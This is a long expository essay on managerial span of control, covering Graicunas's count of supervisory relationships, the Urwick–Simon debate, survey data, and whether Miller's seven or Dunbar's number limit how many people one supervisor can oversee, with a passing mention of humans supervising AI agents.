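# Span of control: how many subordinates one person can supervise, and what determines the number

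## What span of control means and why it matters

Span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to one superior. A span of three is narrow, and a span of forty is wide. Armies, factories, hospitals and government offices all have to choose a span, because nobody can direct an unlimited number of people and every extra supervisor costs a salary. Early writers on management mostly looked for a single best figure; the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, for example, put it at three to six. Later writers have been more interested in the conditions that change how many subordinates one person can supervise well.

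The question has recently come up again for people who supervise AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with limited human direction, using tools such as a web browser or command line. One person can start several agents at once, but someone still has to give each agent its task, help when it gets stuck and check its output, so human time and attention again limit how many agents one person can supervise.

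### Layers, flat and tall organizations

A layer is one level of management in a hierarchy. The lowest layer consists of first-line supervisors, whose subordinates manage nobody. The narrower the spans, the more layers a workforce of a given size needs. An organization with few layers is called flat, and one with many is called tall.

*Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) gives the example of an organization with 600 production workers. With a span of four, it needs 202 supervisors in five layers. With a span of five, it needs 150 in four layers. Dividing 600 by the span gives the number of first-line supervisors, and dividing each layer by the span gives the size of the layer above, rounding up each time, until one person is left at the top. The table adds a span of ten for comparison.

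| Layer, from the bottom | Span of four | Span of five | Span of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-line supervisors | 150 | 120 | 60 |
| Second layer | 38 | 24 | 6 |
| Third layer | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Fourth layer | 3 | 1 | – |
| Fifth layer | 1 | – | – |
| All supervisors | 202 | 150 | 67 |

For N workers and a span of s, the total number of supervisors is roughly N/(s − 1), the sum of the series N/s + N/s² + N/s³ and so on. This gives 200 and 150 for the first two columns; rounding accounts for the other two supervisors. The savings shrink quickly as the span widens. Going from a span of four to a span of five removes 52 supervisors, about a quarter of them, while going from ten to eleven removes only six.

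Meier and Bohte note that most organizations have broad spans at some levels and narrow spans at others, so an organization-wide average can hide these differences.

### The trade-off

The visible cost of narrow spans is salaries, but they also slow communication. Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, pointed out that when members of a large organization must deal with one another through official channels, each matter goes up to a superior they share and then comes back down as an instruction. Every layer lengthens the route and adds another chance for information to be lost. Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, a review of the management literature written at the US Army War College, lists a reduction in omissions and misreadings among the advantages of a flat structure.

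When a superior has a wide span, each subordinate gets less attention. Every added subordinate increases the supervisory load, the time and attention that subordinates require of their superior, but the superior has no more hours in the day. *Span Control* (Henricks, 2001) describes how Pat Harpell, the founder of a marketing company, had 18 people reporting to her, eventually realized that she was the bottleneck, and hired middle managers.

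Simon thought the usual advice to keep spans small did not help anyone choose between these two evils, and he illustrated this with two sensible-sounding proposals for a small health department. In the first, all eleven employees report to the health officer, who keeps getting drawn into details such as treatments at the venereal disease clinic. The proposal is to put a medical officer in charge of the clinics and appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the second, the department already has a layer of this kind. Approvals are slow, and the four best-trained of its twelve employees spend most of their time on administration. The proposal is to abolish the posts of chief inspector and head nurse and have nine people report to the health officer. Simon complained that advocates of narrow spans had suggested three, five and even eleven as the right number without explaining how they got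 there.

But the two proposals contain more than Simon took from them. According to the proposal for a narrow span, some of the staff lack technical training. According to the one for a wide span, the nine employees need little coordination except on policy questions and work schedules, and a secretary can handle the schedules. The advice differs at least partly because the facts differ, and a theory of span has to work with facts such as how competent the subordinates are and how much their jobs depend on one another.

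*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models the trade-off mathematically, adding the hierarchy's wages to the cost of delayed decisions to find the spans that minimize the total. The best spans generally widen toward the bottom, which fits the table above, where most of the supervisors, and so most of the salaries, are in the lowest layer. If wages are left out, the best span is the same at every level.

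Mintzberg's *The Structuring of Organizations* describes a laboratory experiment that Carzo and Yanouzas published in 1969. Groups of fifteen estimated demand for a product in seven areas and decided how much to order. Some groups were flat, with one person supervising the other fourteen, and some were tall, with four levels and a span of two. Carzo and Yanouzas found no significant difference in speed, because the tall groups spent time passing decisions upward and the flat groups spent a similar amount of time on discussion. But the tall groups earned higher profits, apparently because more people had examined each decision before it became final.

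A 1975 field study of salespeople by Ivancevich and Donnelly, which Mintzberg also describes, found the opposite. The flat structure had 115 salespeople under eight managers, who reported to a vice-president. The tall one had 210 salespeople under five levels of management. Salespeople in the flat structure reported less anxiety and performed more efficiently. Sales organizations can differ in many ways besides their shape, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, the two results need not conflict. The laboratory groups had to fit seven estimates into one plan, while a salesperson can often plan visits and close a sale without waiting for a colleague.

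### Why a headcount can mislead

Lyndall Urwick, a British writer on management, held that nobody should directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks. The American retailer Sears, Roebuck seemed to be an exception, since its organization chart showed 100 buyers under one manager. According to Rogers, Urwick replied that the manager had four assistants, so five people shared the supervision and the real span was nearer 20 than 100. (The assistants could equally be counted as a separate layer, which would give the manager a span of four and each assistant a span of 25. Which reading is right depends on whether the assistants could give the buyers orders.) Even 20 is far above six, which Urwick explained by saying that each buyer was responsible for a particular set of goods and their responsibilities did not overlap.

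Ouchi and Dowling (1974), in *Defining the Span of Control*, complained that scholars used the term in so many ways that they could hardly communicate with it. They measured the spans of department managers in retail stores by four methods, which Mintzberg describes. The first was the raw ratio of salespeople to managers. The second adjusted for the time managers spent on the selling floor. The third also counted the help managers got from the stores' buyers in day-to-day supervision. The fourth kept that correction but converted part-time salespeople into full-time equivalents.

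The same department can have a span of anywhere from 8 to 24, depending on how it is calculated. Suppose one manager has twelve salespeople, all of whom work half time. The raw span is 12. Counting only the half of the day that the manager spends on the floor raises the span to 24. Including a buyer who supervises for another quarter of the day lowers it to 16, and then counting the twelve half-time salespeople as six full-time ones lowers it to 8.

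In the stores that Ouchi and Dowling studied, the choice of definition greatly changed the average span and also changed the correlations between span and other features of the organization. Two studies may therefore find different correlations only because they count span differently. Ouchi and Dowling still thought span was a useful measure of how closely a superior is in contact with subordinates, and they proposed a common way of measuring it.

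Average spans can also mislead, because a minority of very large teams pulls up the mean. Harter's *Span of Control*, which reports survey figures from the polling company Gallup, puts the mean number of people reporting to an American manager at 10.9 in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025, while the median stayed at five to six. In the survey, 13% of managers had 25 or more direct subordinates and 37% had fewer than five. Gallup also found that managers spend a median of 40% of their time on their own work, such as serving customers, so a manager with six subordinates may have little more than half the working week for them.

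Mintzberg warns against reading a narrow span as a sign of close control or a wide one as a sign of freedom. A manager with few subordinates may be busy with other duties, and workers in a very large group may be following rules so detailed that nobody needs to supervise them directly. He once spoke to eighty branch managers of large Canadian banks, where wide spans are common, and they talked mostly about their frustration with the rules that head office imposed on them.

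### What determines the number

Six determinants of span of control recur in the literature. The American public administration scholar Luther Gulick named three of them in a 1937 essay: the diversity of the work, its stability over time and its dispersion in space. The other three are the subordinates' competence, how standardized their work is and how much it interlocks. Gulick complained that writers who had settled on three, five, eight or twelve subordinates had paid too little attention to his three variables. Meier and Bohte tested those variables decades later on data from Texas school districts.

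When everyone does the same job with the same materials, a superior has only one job to understand, and the work easily becomes routine. Gulick thought one person could perhaps direct scores of workers under these conditions, but only a few where the work was varied and hard to measure.

**Stability over time.** People who have done a job for years need less supervision than newcomers, and an organization whose staff seldom leave has fewer newcomers to train. Meier and Bohte extend the idea to the cases or materials an organization works on. If the same kinds arrive year after year, more of the work can become routine.

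**Dispersion in space.** An organization in one building allows a wider span, Gulick argued, than the same organization scattered over several cities, where the chief has more trouble finding out what is going on. Rogers already believed in 1972 that fast travel, telecommunications and computers had weakened this effect. It has not vanished, to judge by the Gallup figures. Larger teams have little effect on the engagement of managers who work on site, Harter reports, but can lower that of managers who work from home or in a hybrid arrangement. (Engagement is a measure of the manager's commitment, of course, and only indirectly of how well anyone is supervised.)

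A capable subordinate refers fewer problems to the superior, who can also delegate more to that person. Rogers cautions that delegation can take more of the superior's time than it saves if the subordinate cannot do the task or the assignment is unclear.

An organization can standardize work by setting in advance how people do it, what results they must deliver or what training they must have. Mintzberg argues that each of these replaces some direct supervision and so allows a larger group. His most extreme case is the Bank of America, which at one time had more than 600 branches reporting directly to its San Francisco headquarters. The bank's officers said they wanted self-reliant branch managers, but Mintzberg considers such a span impossible without tight control of results, backed by rules and training. Wide spans may also encourage standardization. *Management Controls in Hierarchies*,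 a field study, found that middle managers with wide spans tend to favor standardized controls over customized ones, which would make sense if they have no time to tailor them.

Work interlocks when what one subordinate does affects what another must do. The superior then has to watch the connections between people as well as the people themselves, and in 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to count those connections. Mintzberg offers another reason why interlocking work goes with small groups. When the tasks are complex, the members have to coordinate by talking to one another, which works badly in a large group. On this account, the span is narrow even though the manager may supervise very little.

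These conditions can conflict. Meyer studied 254 finance departments of state and local governments and found the narrowest spans in the departments with the most expertise, even though highly trained people ought to need little supervision. His explanation, which Mintzberg accepts, was that the experts had to consult one another constantly. Highly competent professionals do work in large groups when each serves their own clients, as in most accounting firms, but groups of equally competent people stay small when their work is interdependent, as in a research laboratory.

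## Graicunas's count of supervisory relationships

Sir Ian Hamilton published his range of three to six subordinates in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921). He argued from experience that someone who divides all his work between two experienced branch heads will not have enough to do, because they will send him too few referrals (problems they cannot settle themselves). Three heads will keep him fairly busy, and six will give most bosses a ten-hour day. As a warning, Hamilton described a politician who took over Munitions for a time, gave seventeen subchiefs direct access to himself, nearly died of overwork and held up everyone else's work.

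Hamilton added what he called a by-law, that the less responsibility each member of a group has, the larger the group can be. He therefore recommended groups of closer to three people near the top of an organization and closer to six at the bottom.

Graicunas, who was born in Chicago and had degrees in accounting and mechanical engineering, worked in Paris. His 1933 paper tried to give the rule a theoretical basis. *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011) reports that Urwick helped Graicunas formulate the paper. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted it together with Gulick's essay on the diversity, stability and dispersion of work.

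Graicunas wrote that armies had limited spans of control for centuries, but businesses still treated the matter as open. He quoted an account of a dinner at which the president of General Electric said that eight or nine people reported to him, that this was too many, and that he was reorganizing to cut the number to four or five. Graicunas blamed much of the problem on ambition. Subordinates want to report as high up as they can, superiors gain prestige by adding departments, and a superior with too many subordinates usually sees any attempt to remove some as an attack on his competence. Because experience alone had not settled the question, Graicunas offered a theory based partly on psychology, since most people can repeat back only about six digits, and partly on arithmetic.

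### Counting the relationships

Graicunas thought that most supervisors measure their burden wrongly because they count only the people who report to them. In his example, a superior called Tom has two subordinates, Dick and Harry, but six relationships to think about. Tom deals with each of them alone, which makes two direct single relationships. He can also deal with them together, which adds two direct group relationships, because Dick behaves differently when Harry is in the room, and Harry when Dick is. Dick's opinion of Harry and Harry's opinion of Dick are two cross relationships, which Tom has to keep in mind when he arranges work that they must do together in his absence.

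The general formula follows from the same reasoning. With n subordinates there are n single relationships. Each subordinate has an opinion of the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) cross relationships. The group relationships take a little more work. Suppose there are four subordinates, and consider Tom's dealings with Dick. Each of the other three may be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. In one of them nobody else is there, and that is the single relationship already counted, so seven remain. The same holds for each of the four, and 4 × 7 = 28. For n subordinates the number is n(2ⁿ/2 − 1), and adding everything together gives

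n(2ⁿ/2 + n − 1).

Graicunas called this the maximum count. His minimum count includes each pair of subordinates once instead of twice and each possible group once instead of once per member, which gives a total of 2ⁿ + n(n − 1)/2 − 1.

| Subordinates | Single | Cross | Group | Maximum total | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
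| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 78 |
| 7 | 7 | 42 | 441 | 490 | 148 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 | 283 |

The single, cross and group columns use the maximum count. A fifth subordinate brings twenty relationships and adds nine to each of his four colleagues, raising the total from 44 to 100. With twelve subordinates, the total is 24,708. Hamilton's politician, with seventeen, would have had more than 1.1 million. Graicunas believed that such growth explained many notorious military disasters, but he did not name any.

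### Where the limit of four comes from

The table alone does not set a limit on subordinates, because the limit also depends on how many relationships a supervisor can handle. Graicunas simply assumed a maximum of 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. He concluded that a superior should have no more than five subordinates and most probably only four.

But 12 and 28 are the totals for four subordinates. If he had assumed 20 and 75, the same argument would have given a limit of five, and 56 and 1,016 would have given eight. Strictly, his own assumption rules out five as well. He reported no observations of supervisors to support the figures. At most, he wrote in a note beside his table that one can easily remember every combination of four subordinates but that with five the groups become "a maze of confusion". That may well be true of someone reading his chart, but a supervisor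 doesn't have to recite the combinations and can deal with them as they come up.

Graicunas argued that adding subordinates stops being worthwhile at the fifth, who raises complexity by 127% but working capacity by only 20%. But going from four people to five is a 25% increase. The 20% figure is right only if the superior counts as one of the workers, so that five people become six. A later restatement, which Rogers quotes, gives the figure as 25%.

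The 127% figure is correct, but the fifth subordinate is not a special case. By the same formula, the third subordinate raises the total by 200% and the fourth by 144%, and Graicunas had no objection to either. The curve has no bend after the fourth subordinate, although Nickols suggests one when he writes that the number of relationships rises exponentially from there. The percentage increase in relationships does grow steadily relative to the percentage increase in staff from the fourth subordinate onward, but no number stands out as the place to stop.

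A more serious weakness is that the count gives every relationship equal weight. Graicunas recognized this, but he said that nobody could assign comparable weights to the different varieties, and he thought it safest to use the most inclusive count. That choice largely determines the result, because group relationships make up 1,016 of the 1,080 for eight subordinates. Without them, the total for n subordinates is n², or 64 for eight, and adding a fifth subordinate raises the total by 56% instead of 127%.

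Most of the groups Graicunas counted will seldom or never meet. Eight people can form 247 different groups of two or more, and meeting a different one every working day would take a manager about a year. Nelson (1966), in *Management Theory and the Economic Size of Organizations*, gives the example of a life insurance company where the actuary, the controller and the agency director report to the same executive. The actuary may see the controller constantly and the agency director rarely. The formula doesn't account for how often relationships need attention or how much they need each time, which is what matters to the executive.

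Nelson also pointed out an error in the other direction. Graicunas counted cross relationships only between pairs, but three or four subordinates can also have dealings among themselves, so the number of possible relationships is larger still. Nelson was willing to overlook such details, and found it hard to escape the principle that the potential for inefficiency grows geometrically with the number of subordinates. This is a fair statement about potential, but a manager with six subordinates cannot use it to tell whether a seventh would be too many.

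People nevertheless still cite Graicunas's figures, even some who reach the opposite conclusion. *More Direct Reports Make Life Easier*, a 2012 Harvard Business Review post, recommends wider spans but cites the increase from 490 to 1,080 potential interactions when a manager goes from seven subordinates to eight.

### Work that does not interlock

Graicunas exempted routine work from his limit. He wrote that cross and group relationships matter much less where one subordinate's work does not come into contact with another's. This is often true at the lowest level of an organization, where each worker has an assigned task and little to do with colleagues.

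When subordinates' work does not interlock, the cross and group terms drop out of Graicunas's formula, leaving only n, the number of subordinates. Ten subordinates then mean ten relationships and forty mean forty, so the load grows in proportion to the number of people, and the limit depends on how much time each of them needs. By this count, a superior who can manage the 44 relationships of four interlocking subordinates could also manage 44 people who work separately. That figure is unreliable because it again treats every relationship as equally demanding, but it shows how heavily Graicunas's case depends on interlocking work.

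Partial separation also reduces the number of relationships a good deal. If eight subordinates form two teams of four, and the superior never has to think about the two teams together, the total is twice 44, or 88, instead of 1,080. Graicunas gave the example of a British infantry division in the First World War. Its general had six direct subordinates, which seems to break the rule, but three of them commanded uniform infantry brigades and had no regular cross relationships. If each brigade commander counts once and the other three subordinates interlock fully, the general has 21 relationships, fewer than the 44 of a superior with four interlocking subordinates. Graicunas thought the same held for a head office with branches or subsidiary companies that are far apart and have few technical dealings with one another.

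(The minimum count is not the count for such cases. Nickols labels the maximum formula as the one for interdependent work and the minimum as the one for independent work, but in Graicunas's paper they are two ways of counting the same relationships, and both include every possible group.)

Graicunas believed that he had also explained Hamilton's by-law. He reasoned that people near the top have more freedom and responsibility, so their work touches that of their colleagues more often, and spans must be narrower there. But responsible jobs do not always overlap in this way. According to Rogers, Sears, Roebuck put 13 regional vice-presidents directly under its president after the Second World War, each with full authority over everything in his territory except purchasing. By Hamilton's by-law, the president should have had only about three subordinates with that much responsibility, but by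 Graicunas's reasoning 13 might be acceptable, because the regions were largely separate. The later mathematical model in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* also produces Hamilton's pattern of wider spans lower down, but because of wage costs.

Graicunas expected his principle to become more important because businesses were becoming more specialized. Specialists who each handle one function need more coordination than managers who each run a whole branch.

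### Urwick's rule and Simon's objection

Urwick based his limit of five or six subordinates on this argument. He applied it only where their work interlocks, which restates Graicunas's exemption more briefly. His limit is slightly higher than Graicunas's, but six subordinates bring 222 relationships, five times the 44 that Graicunas thought a superior could manage. Later accounts confused the two limits. *La «amplitud del control» de los dirigentes como principio de organización* (1960), a Spanish summary of an Italian article by Marco Fertonani, wrongly gives 222 relationships as Graicunas's maximum.

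Other writers adjusted the rule to the kind of work. According to the same summary, Davis allowed 15 or 20 subordinates where the work requires no intellectual effort. For managers higher up, he put the range at three to seven and the best number at five.

Urwick defended his limit mainly by pointing to the harm done when a superior has too many subordinates. In a passage that Nickols quotes, he wrote that nothing "rots morale more quickly" than poor communication and the feeling that those in authority don't know their own minds. He thought too wide a span was the most likely cause of both. He accepted that flatter organizations save money and push initiative downward, but argued that confusion and indecision often cost more.

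Urwick's rule can be made to fit almost any organization. When critics named a successful one with a wide span, he answered that the subordinates' work did not interlock, as with the Sears buyers. He may have been right about the buyers, but neither he nor Graicunas gave a way to measure how much work interlocks. Unless someone judges that before looking at the span, no company can count as an exception to the rule.

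Simon criticized the unqualified advice to keep the number of subordinates small, "say six". He compared such principles to proverbs, which often come in contradictory pairs, like "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". The advice to keep spans narrow conflicts with the advice to keep layers few, and Simon argued that a pair of opposing principles adds little to knowledge without a way to tell which one applies.

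Simon's complaint that nobody had explained the choice of number was largely right. Graicunas had tried to explain it, in a volume that Simon cites, but he in effect assumed that a superior can handle as many relationships as four subordinates create.

Urwick's qualification does not remove the conflict either. Simon expected narrow spans to produce red tape in large organizations "with complex interrelations between members". The more subordinates' work interlocks, the more matters have to go up to a shared superior. Urwick wants a narrow span only where work interlocks heavily, so the two pieces of advice conflict most in the cases for which he intended his rule. Letting subordinates settle matters directly with each other would reduce the conflict. The superior would no longer have to deal with every cross relationship, so Simon's concern about red tape and Graicunas's arithmetic would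 both carry less weight.

*A Blast at the Past* (Georgiou, 2013) showed that Gulick, the main target of Simon's essay, claimed no fixed best number. Gulick had complained, much as Simon did later, that nobody had studied the question well enough to settle it, and he attributed the disagreement among authorities partly to differences between executives and partly to differences in the work. Georgiou concludes that Simon was asking for a general optimum, while Gulick thought the answer depended on circumstances. This answers one of the criticisms of Gulick but is a weaker defence of Graicunas and Urwick, who did name a number.

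Nelson treated Simon's contradiction as an ordinary trade-off. He argued that an organization can ease it by making dealings between superior and subordinate less frequent or less demanding, for example through training, thorough planning and clear delegation. A foreman in a production shop where the procedures and output targets are precisely known can generally supervise more workers than one in a shop that makes each order to a different specification. Nelson also cited the Roman Catholic Church, which has lasted for centuries with a very wide span. He attributed this to slow changes in its policies, its elaborate guidelines for decisions and the long training of its clergy.

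### The survey of company presidents

In 1951 the American Management Association surveyed 141 companies, 100 of them with more than 5,000 employees. Rogers reproduces the results for the large companies. Of their 100 presidents, 26 had six or fewer executives reporting to them, 50 had between seven and twelve, and 24 had thirteen or more, the most being 24. (Rogers's text says that 20 presidents had fewer than seven, which leaves out six presidents who had just one.) Eighty-three of the 100 had more than Graicunas's upper limit of five.

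These figures were used in a dispute that ran from 1955 to 1957. According to *La «amplitud del control» de los dirigentes como principio de organización*, the American W. Suojanen opened it by rejecting both Hamilton's rule and Graicunas's mathematics. He argued that Hamilton's rule came from the army, where a commander at the front often has to act on his own judgment and keep modifying his orders. Civilian work is more routine, he said, so military experience is a poor guide to it. He also argued that Graicunas's formula covers only the formal organization, while mutual liking and team spirit create an informal one that greatly reduces the complexity a superior has to deal with.

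The point about informal organization is the stronger of the two. Graicunas had already exempted routine work, but he treated every relationship between Dick and Harry as a burden on Tom. If Dick and Harry get on well, they may settle matters between themselves that would otherwise go to Tom, so their relationship can reduce his work.

Urwick replied in 1956 that the survey supported his principle for the average kind of company, but the figures don't seem to support that claim. Among the 41 smaller companies, 25 presidents had seven or more subordinates, and the median for all 141 companies was between eight and nine. Simon published his own reply in *Advanced Management* in 1957, and Suojanen returned to the subject there that September.

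Urwick could have made a better defense by arguing that a survey of what companies do cannot establish what they ought to do. The president of General Electric had eight or nine subordinates and wanted fewer. The survey did not measure how well the presidents supervised anyone, or how much their subordinates' work interlocked. Still, Graicunas expected work to interlock most among the heads of a large company's departments. If a fifth or sixth subordinate of this kind made the president's job unmanageable, it would be odd for most large companies to keep that many.

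Ernest Dale, who conducted the survey, thought many of the wide spans were deliberate. Presidents wanted to improve communication by dealing directly with more people, and companies were cutting out middle managers and giving more authority to those below. IBM had removed a layer of management and passed its duties to plant managers and foremen. Sears gave key executives more subordinates than they could supervise closely, so that the subordinates would have to take on more responsibility.

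But spans also reflect the habits of individual managers. Some Sears store managers had created intermediate supervisors against company policy, and Rogers describes how Sears made them swap stores with managers who delegated freely, hoping that all the stores would end up with wide spans. The managers who delegated removed the intermediate supervisors in their new stores, but the others created new ones in theirs. Graicunas assumed that every superior had the same capacity, and a count of relationships cannot explain why two people in similar jobs choose such different spans.

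By 1957 a Professor Meij was proposing a compromise that kept the limit on spans as a fundamental principle, dropped the attempt to calculate it, and accepted that informal organization exists. He thought subordinates could coordinate themselves only at the highest levels, so the limit was needed mainly in the middle of an organization, which nearly reverses Hamilton's by-law. Gerald Fisch went further in 1963, estimating that a manager at the top of one of the largest corporations could probably control up to 50 subordinates, where Hamilton would have advised about three. Fisch described such a manager as making one broad decision and leaving everything else, including problems between subordinates, to experienced people he trusts.

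## Miller's seven and Dunbar's number as grounds for a limit

Graicunas based his limit partly on the six or so digits that most people can repeat back. Psychologists have since measured such limits more carefully. George Miller's seven comes from experiments on perception and memory, and Robin Dunbar's 150 from a comparison of primate brains. If either number applied to supervision, it would limit the span of control no matter how well the work was organized.

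### What Miller measured

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) discussed two main kinds of experiment. One tests how many values of a single quality people can tell apart. Pollack played tones of different pitch and asked listeners to identify each by number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. Miller expressed the results in bits, where b bits are enough to choose among 2ᵇ equally likely possibilities. Pollack's listeners never got beyond about 2.5 bits, or six pitches, however many tones he used. People could distinguish about five levels of loudness and four of saltiness, but 10 to 15 positions of a pointer on a line. Miller put the average at about 6.5 values.

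The other kind of experiment tests immediate memory. Someone reads out a list at one item per second, and the listener tries to repeat it. People manage about seven decimal digits, nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or five short English words. A word chosen from a list of a thousand carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit, yet people can repeat more than half as many words as binary digits. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, his term for familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

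People can remember more by building bigger chunks. Sidney Smith, a psychologist, could repeat twelve digits between 0 and 7. He then practiced translating each group of three binary digits into one of these digits as he heard them, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. Twelve chunks of three gave him 36 binary digits, and with larger groups he reached about 40.

Miller suspected that the repeated appearance of seven was only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Telling tones apart is limited by the amount of information, while repeating a list is limited by the number of chunks, and he called these "quite different kinds of limitations".

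Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed many experiments and lowered the estimated limit for memory to about four chunks, with averages between three and five. People often recall more items than this because they combine several items into one chunk. The twelve letters FBICBSIBMIRS make only four chunks for someone who recognizes two government agencies and two companies. To find the underlying limit, an experimenter has to prevent such grouping, for example by presenting too much at once or by making people keep repeating one word while they take in the list.

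### From seven items to seven subordinates

An argument from these experiments to a limit on subordinates would have to go like this:

1. A person can hold only about seven chunks in mind at once, or four on Cowan's estimate.
2. Each subordinate takes up one chunk.
3. A supervisor has to hold all the subordinates in mind at once.
4. Therefore nobody can supervise more than seven people, or four.

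The experiments support only the first step. Counting each subordinate as one chunk could set the limit too low, because a manager who knows the night shift well may think of the whole shift as one chunk. It could also set the limit too high, because a subordinate with a late delivery and an angry customer may take up several.

A limit on memory would limit the span of control in this way only if a supervisor had to keep everyone in mind at once. Supervisors mostly deal with people one after another, and they can check their notes or ask when they have forgotten something. Cowan left out experiments in which the items stay in view during recall, because people can then look again and refresh their memory, as a supervisor nearly always can.

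Still, the premise is sometimes true, since a manager dividing up a project with six interlocking jobs may have to weigh all six together. Cowan describes a task in which people hear a continuous series of items and must compare each one with the item three places earlier. The task is hard even though only three items matter, probably because constantly updating the list uses some of the capacity needed to store it. This lends some support to Urwick's view that spans should be narrow where work interlocks. But the relevant number is how many people's work a single decision involves, which may be far smaller than the number of subordinates.

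### Dunbar's regression and its critics

Dunbar, in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), proposed that brain size limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of. His measure was the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Across 36 genera of primates, the ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in average group size. In *Co-evolution of Neocortex Size, Group Size and Language in Humans* (1993), he applied the relationship to people. With N for group size and C for the neocortex ratio, the fitted line is

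log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C.

The human neocortex ratio is about 4.1, for which Dunbar's regression line predicts a group of 147.8 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231. The line is steep, so a ratio 10% higher would raise the prediction by 38%. Dunbar also had to extend the line well beyond his data, because the human ratio is about 50% larger than that of any other primate.

Dunbar then looked for human groups of the predicted size. In nine traditional societies with reliable censuses, villages and clans averaged 148 people. This is weaker support than it seems, because people in such societies also live in camps of 30 to 50 and belong to tribes of 500 to 2,500, and Dunbar was looking for any level that matched.

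Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the analysis with more species and with methods that account for similarities between closely related species. Their estimates ranged from 16 to 109, depending on the method and the measure of brain size. The model they considered best gave 69, with a 95% interval from 4 to 292, and they concluded that it was futile to name any one number. They also objected that the regression predicts an average group size, while people cite the result as a maximum. Dunbar had defended his use of averages in 1993, arguing that a primate group at its largest is usually about to split, so the average better indicates the size that can hold together.

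Dunbar (2021), in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His ‘Number’ Still Counts*, replied that his critics had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary least squares treats the brain measurements as exact, so errors in them make the fitted line too flat. According to Dunbar, it predicts a human group size of 71, while his own method, reduced major axis regression, gives 158 from the same data. He added that primates fall into four grades, each with its own line, and that a prediction for humans should use the line for their grade.

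In *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, published in The Conversation, the three critics replied that Dunbar's method makes the line too steep. When they applied the method to their larger data set, it gave 290 for all primates and 404 for monkeys and apes alone.

| Analysis | Estimated group size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, reduced major axis, 36 genera | 148 | 100–231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, preferred model | 69 | 4–292 |
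| Lindenfors and colleagues, lowest estimate | 16 | 2–128 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, highest estimate | 109 | 5–520 |
| The Conversation, reduced major axis, all primates | 290 | 226–372 |
| The Conversation, reduced major axis, monkeys and apes | 404 | 301–543 |

Dunbar may be right that least squares is a poor choice here, but on the larger data set his own method gives intervals that do not include 150. The evidence for the underlying correlation is stronger than the evidence for the number. Dunbar and Shultz (2023) found that the neocortex ratio strongly predicted group size among 25 species of monkeys and apes, but that doesn't make it safe to extrapolate to a species far outside the range of the data.

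### From 150 relationships to 150 subordinates

If Dunbar is right that people can keep up only about 150 relationships, a supervisor could have no more than about 150 subordinates, since each presumably requires some relationship. Relationships with family and friends would lower the limit further. The Swedish Tax Authority restructured its offices to stay within 150 people, and Lindenfors and colleagues remarked that this seemed to assume that the employees had no family or friends outside work.

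The inference also assumes that supervising someone makes the same demands as keeping up a relationship of the kind Dunbar counts. Dunbar says that the number covers meaningful relationships, not acquaintances, and that people may know as many as 1,500 others by name. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, a review article, gives averages of 154 people for Christmas card lists and 144 for American wedding guest lists. But a manager can know someone well enough to invite them to a wedding and still have no time to check their work, or can supervise people they barely know if they have good figures on their output.

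Even if the premise held, 150 would be too high to explain most managers' spans. In the 1951 survey, no president of a large company had more than 24 direct subordinates. It is hard to believe that they stopped there because they could not maintain more relationships.

Much of the evidence in Dunbar's 1993 paper concerns how large a group can grow before it needs a formal hierarchy. The Hutterites, a religious group who farm communally in North America, split their communities at about 150 people because peer pressure alone no longer keeps order in larger ones. Dunbar also cites army companies, which have 100 to 200 soldiers, but a company normally consists of three or four platoons and a headquarters unit, so its commander does not supervise every soldier directly. If anything, 150 is the size at which a group starts to need supervisors, rather than the number of people each supervisor could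 handle.

Dunbar's argument about time in the same paper is closer to a supervisor's problem. Monkeys and apes keep their groups together by grooming, which they can do with only one partner at a time, and they spend more time on it in larger groups. Dunbar calculated that people who relied on grooming would need to spend 42% of the day on it to maintain a group of 148, while primates can spare only about 20%. He suggested that language evolved partly because a speaker can reach several listeners at once. A supervisor can also save time by briefing a whole team together, but a subordinate who is stuck usually needs individual help.

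### Divided attention and the cost of switching

The best psychological argument for a limit is that people attend less well to several things at once than to one, and lose time when they switch between tasks. Laboratory experiments show both effects. The argument doesn't require a supervisor to remember every subordinate at once.

Pollack also asked listeners to judge the pitch and loudness of the same tone. People can distinguish about six pitches and five levels of loudness, so listeners who judged both together as well as each alone would have distinguished about 28 combinations, or 4.8 bits. They managed about nine, or 3.1 bits. Miller concluded that people can judge several things at once, but only crudely. A supervisor who tries to watch several people at once can therefore expect to notice less about each, although judging tones is very different from judging someone's work.

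Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001), in *Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching*, measured the extra time people take when they switch between tasks. In their first experiment, twelve students sorted cards showing geometric objects, sometimes using the same rule for a whole deck and sometimes alternating between two rules. Each switch added 545 to 582 milliseconds, compared with using the same rule throughout, when each rule concerned one feature, such as shape or size. When each rule combined two features, the extra time rose to 1,386 milliseconds, and the average time per card went from about 1.75 seconds to 3.08.

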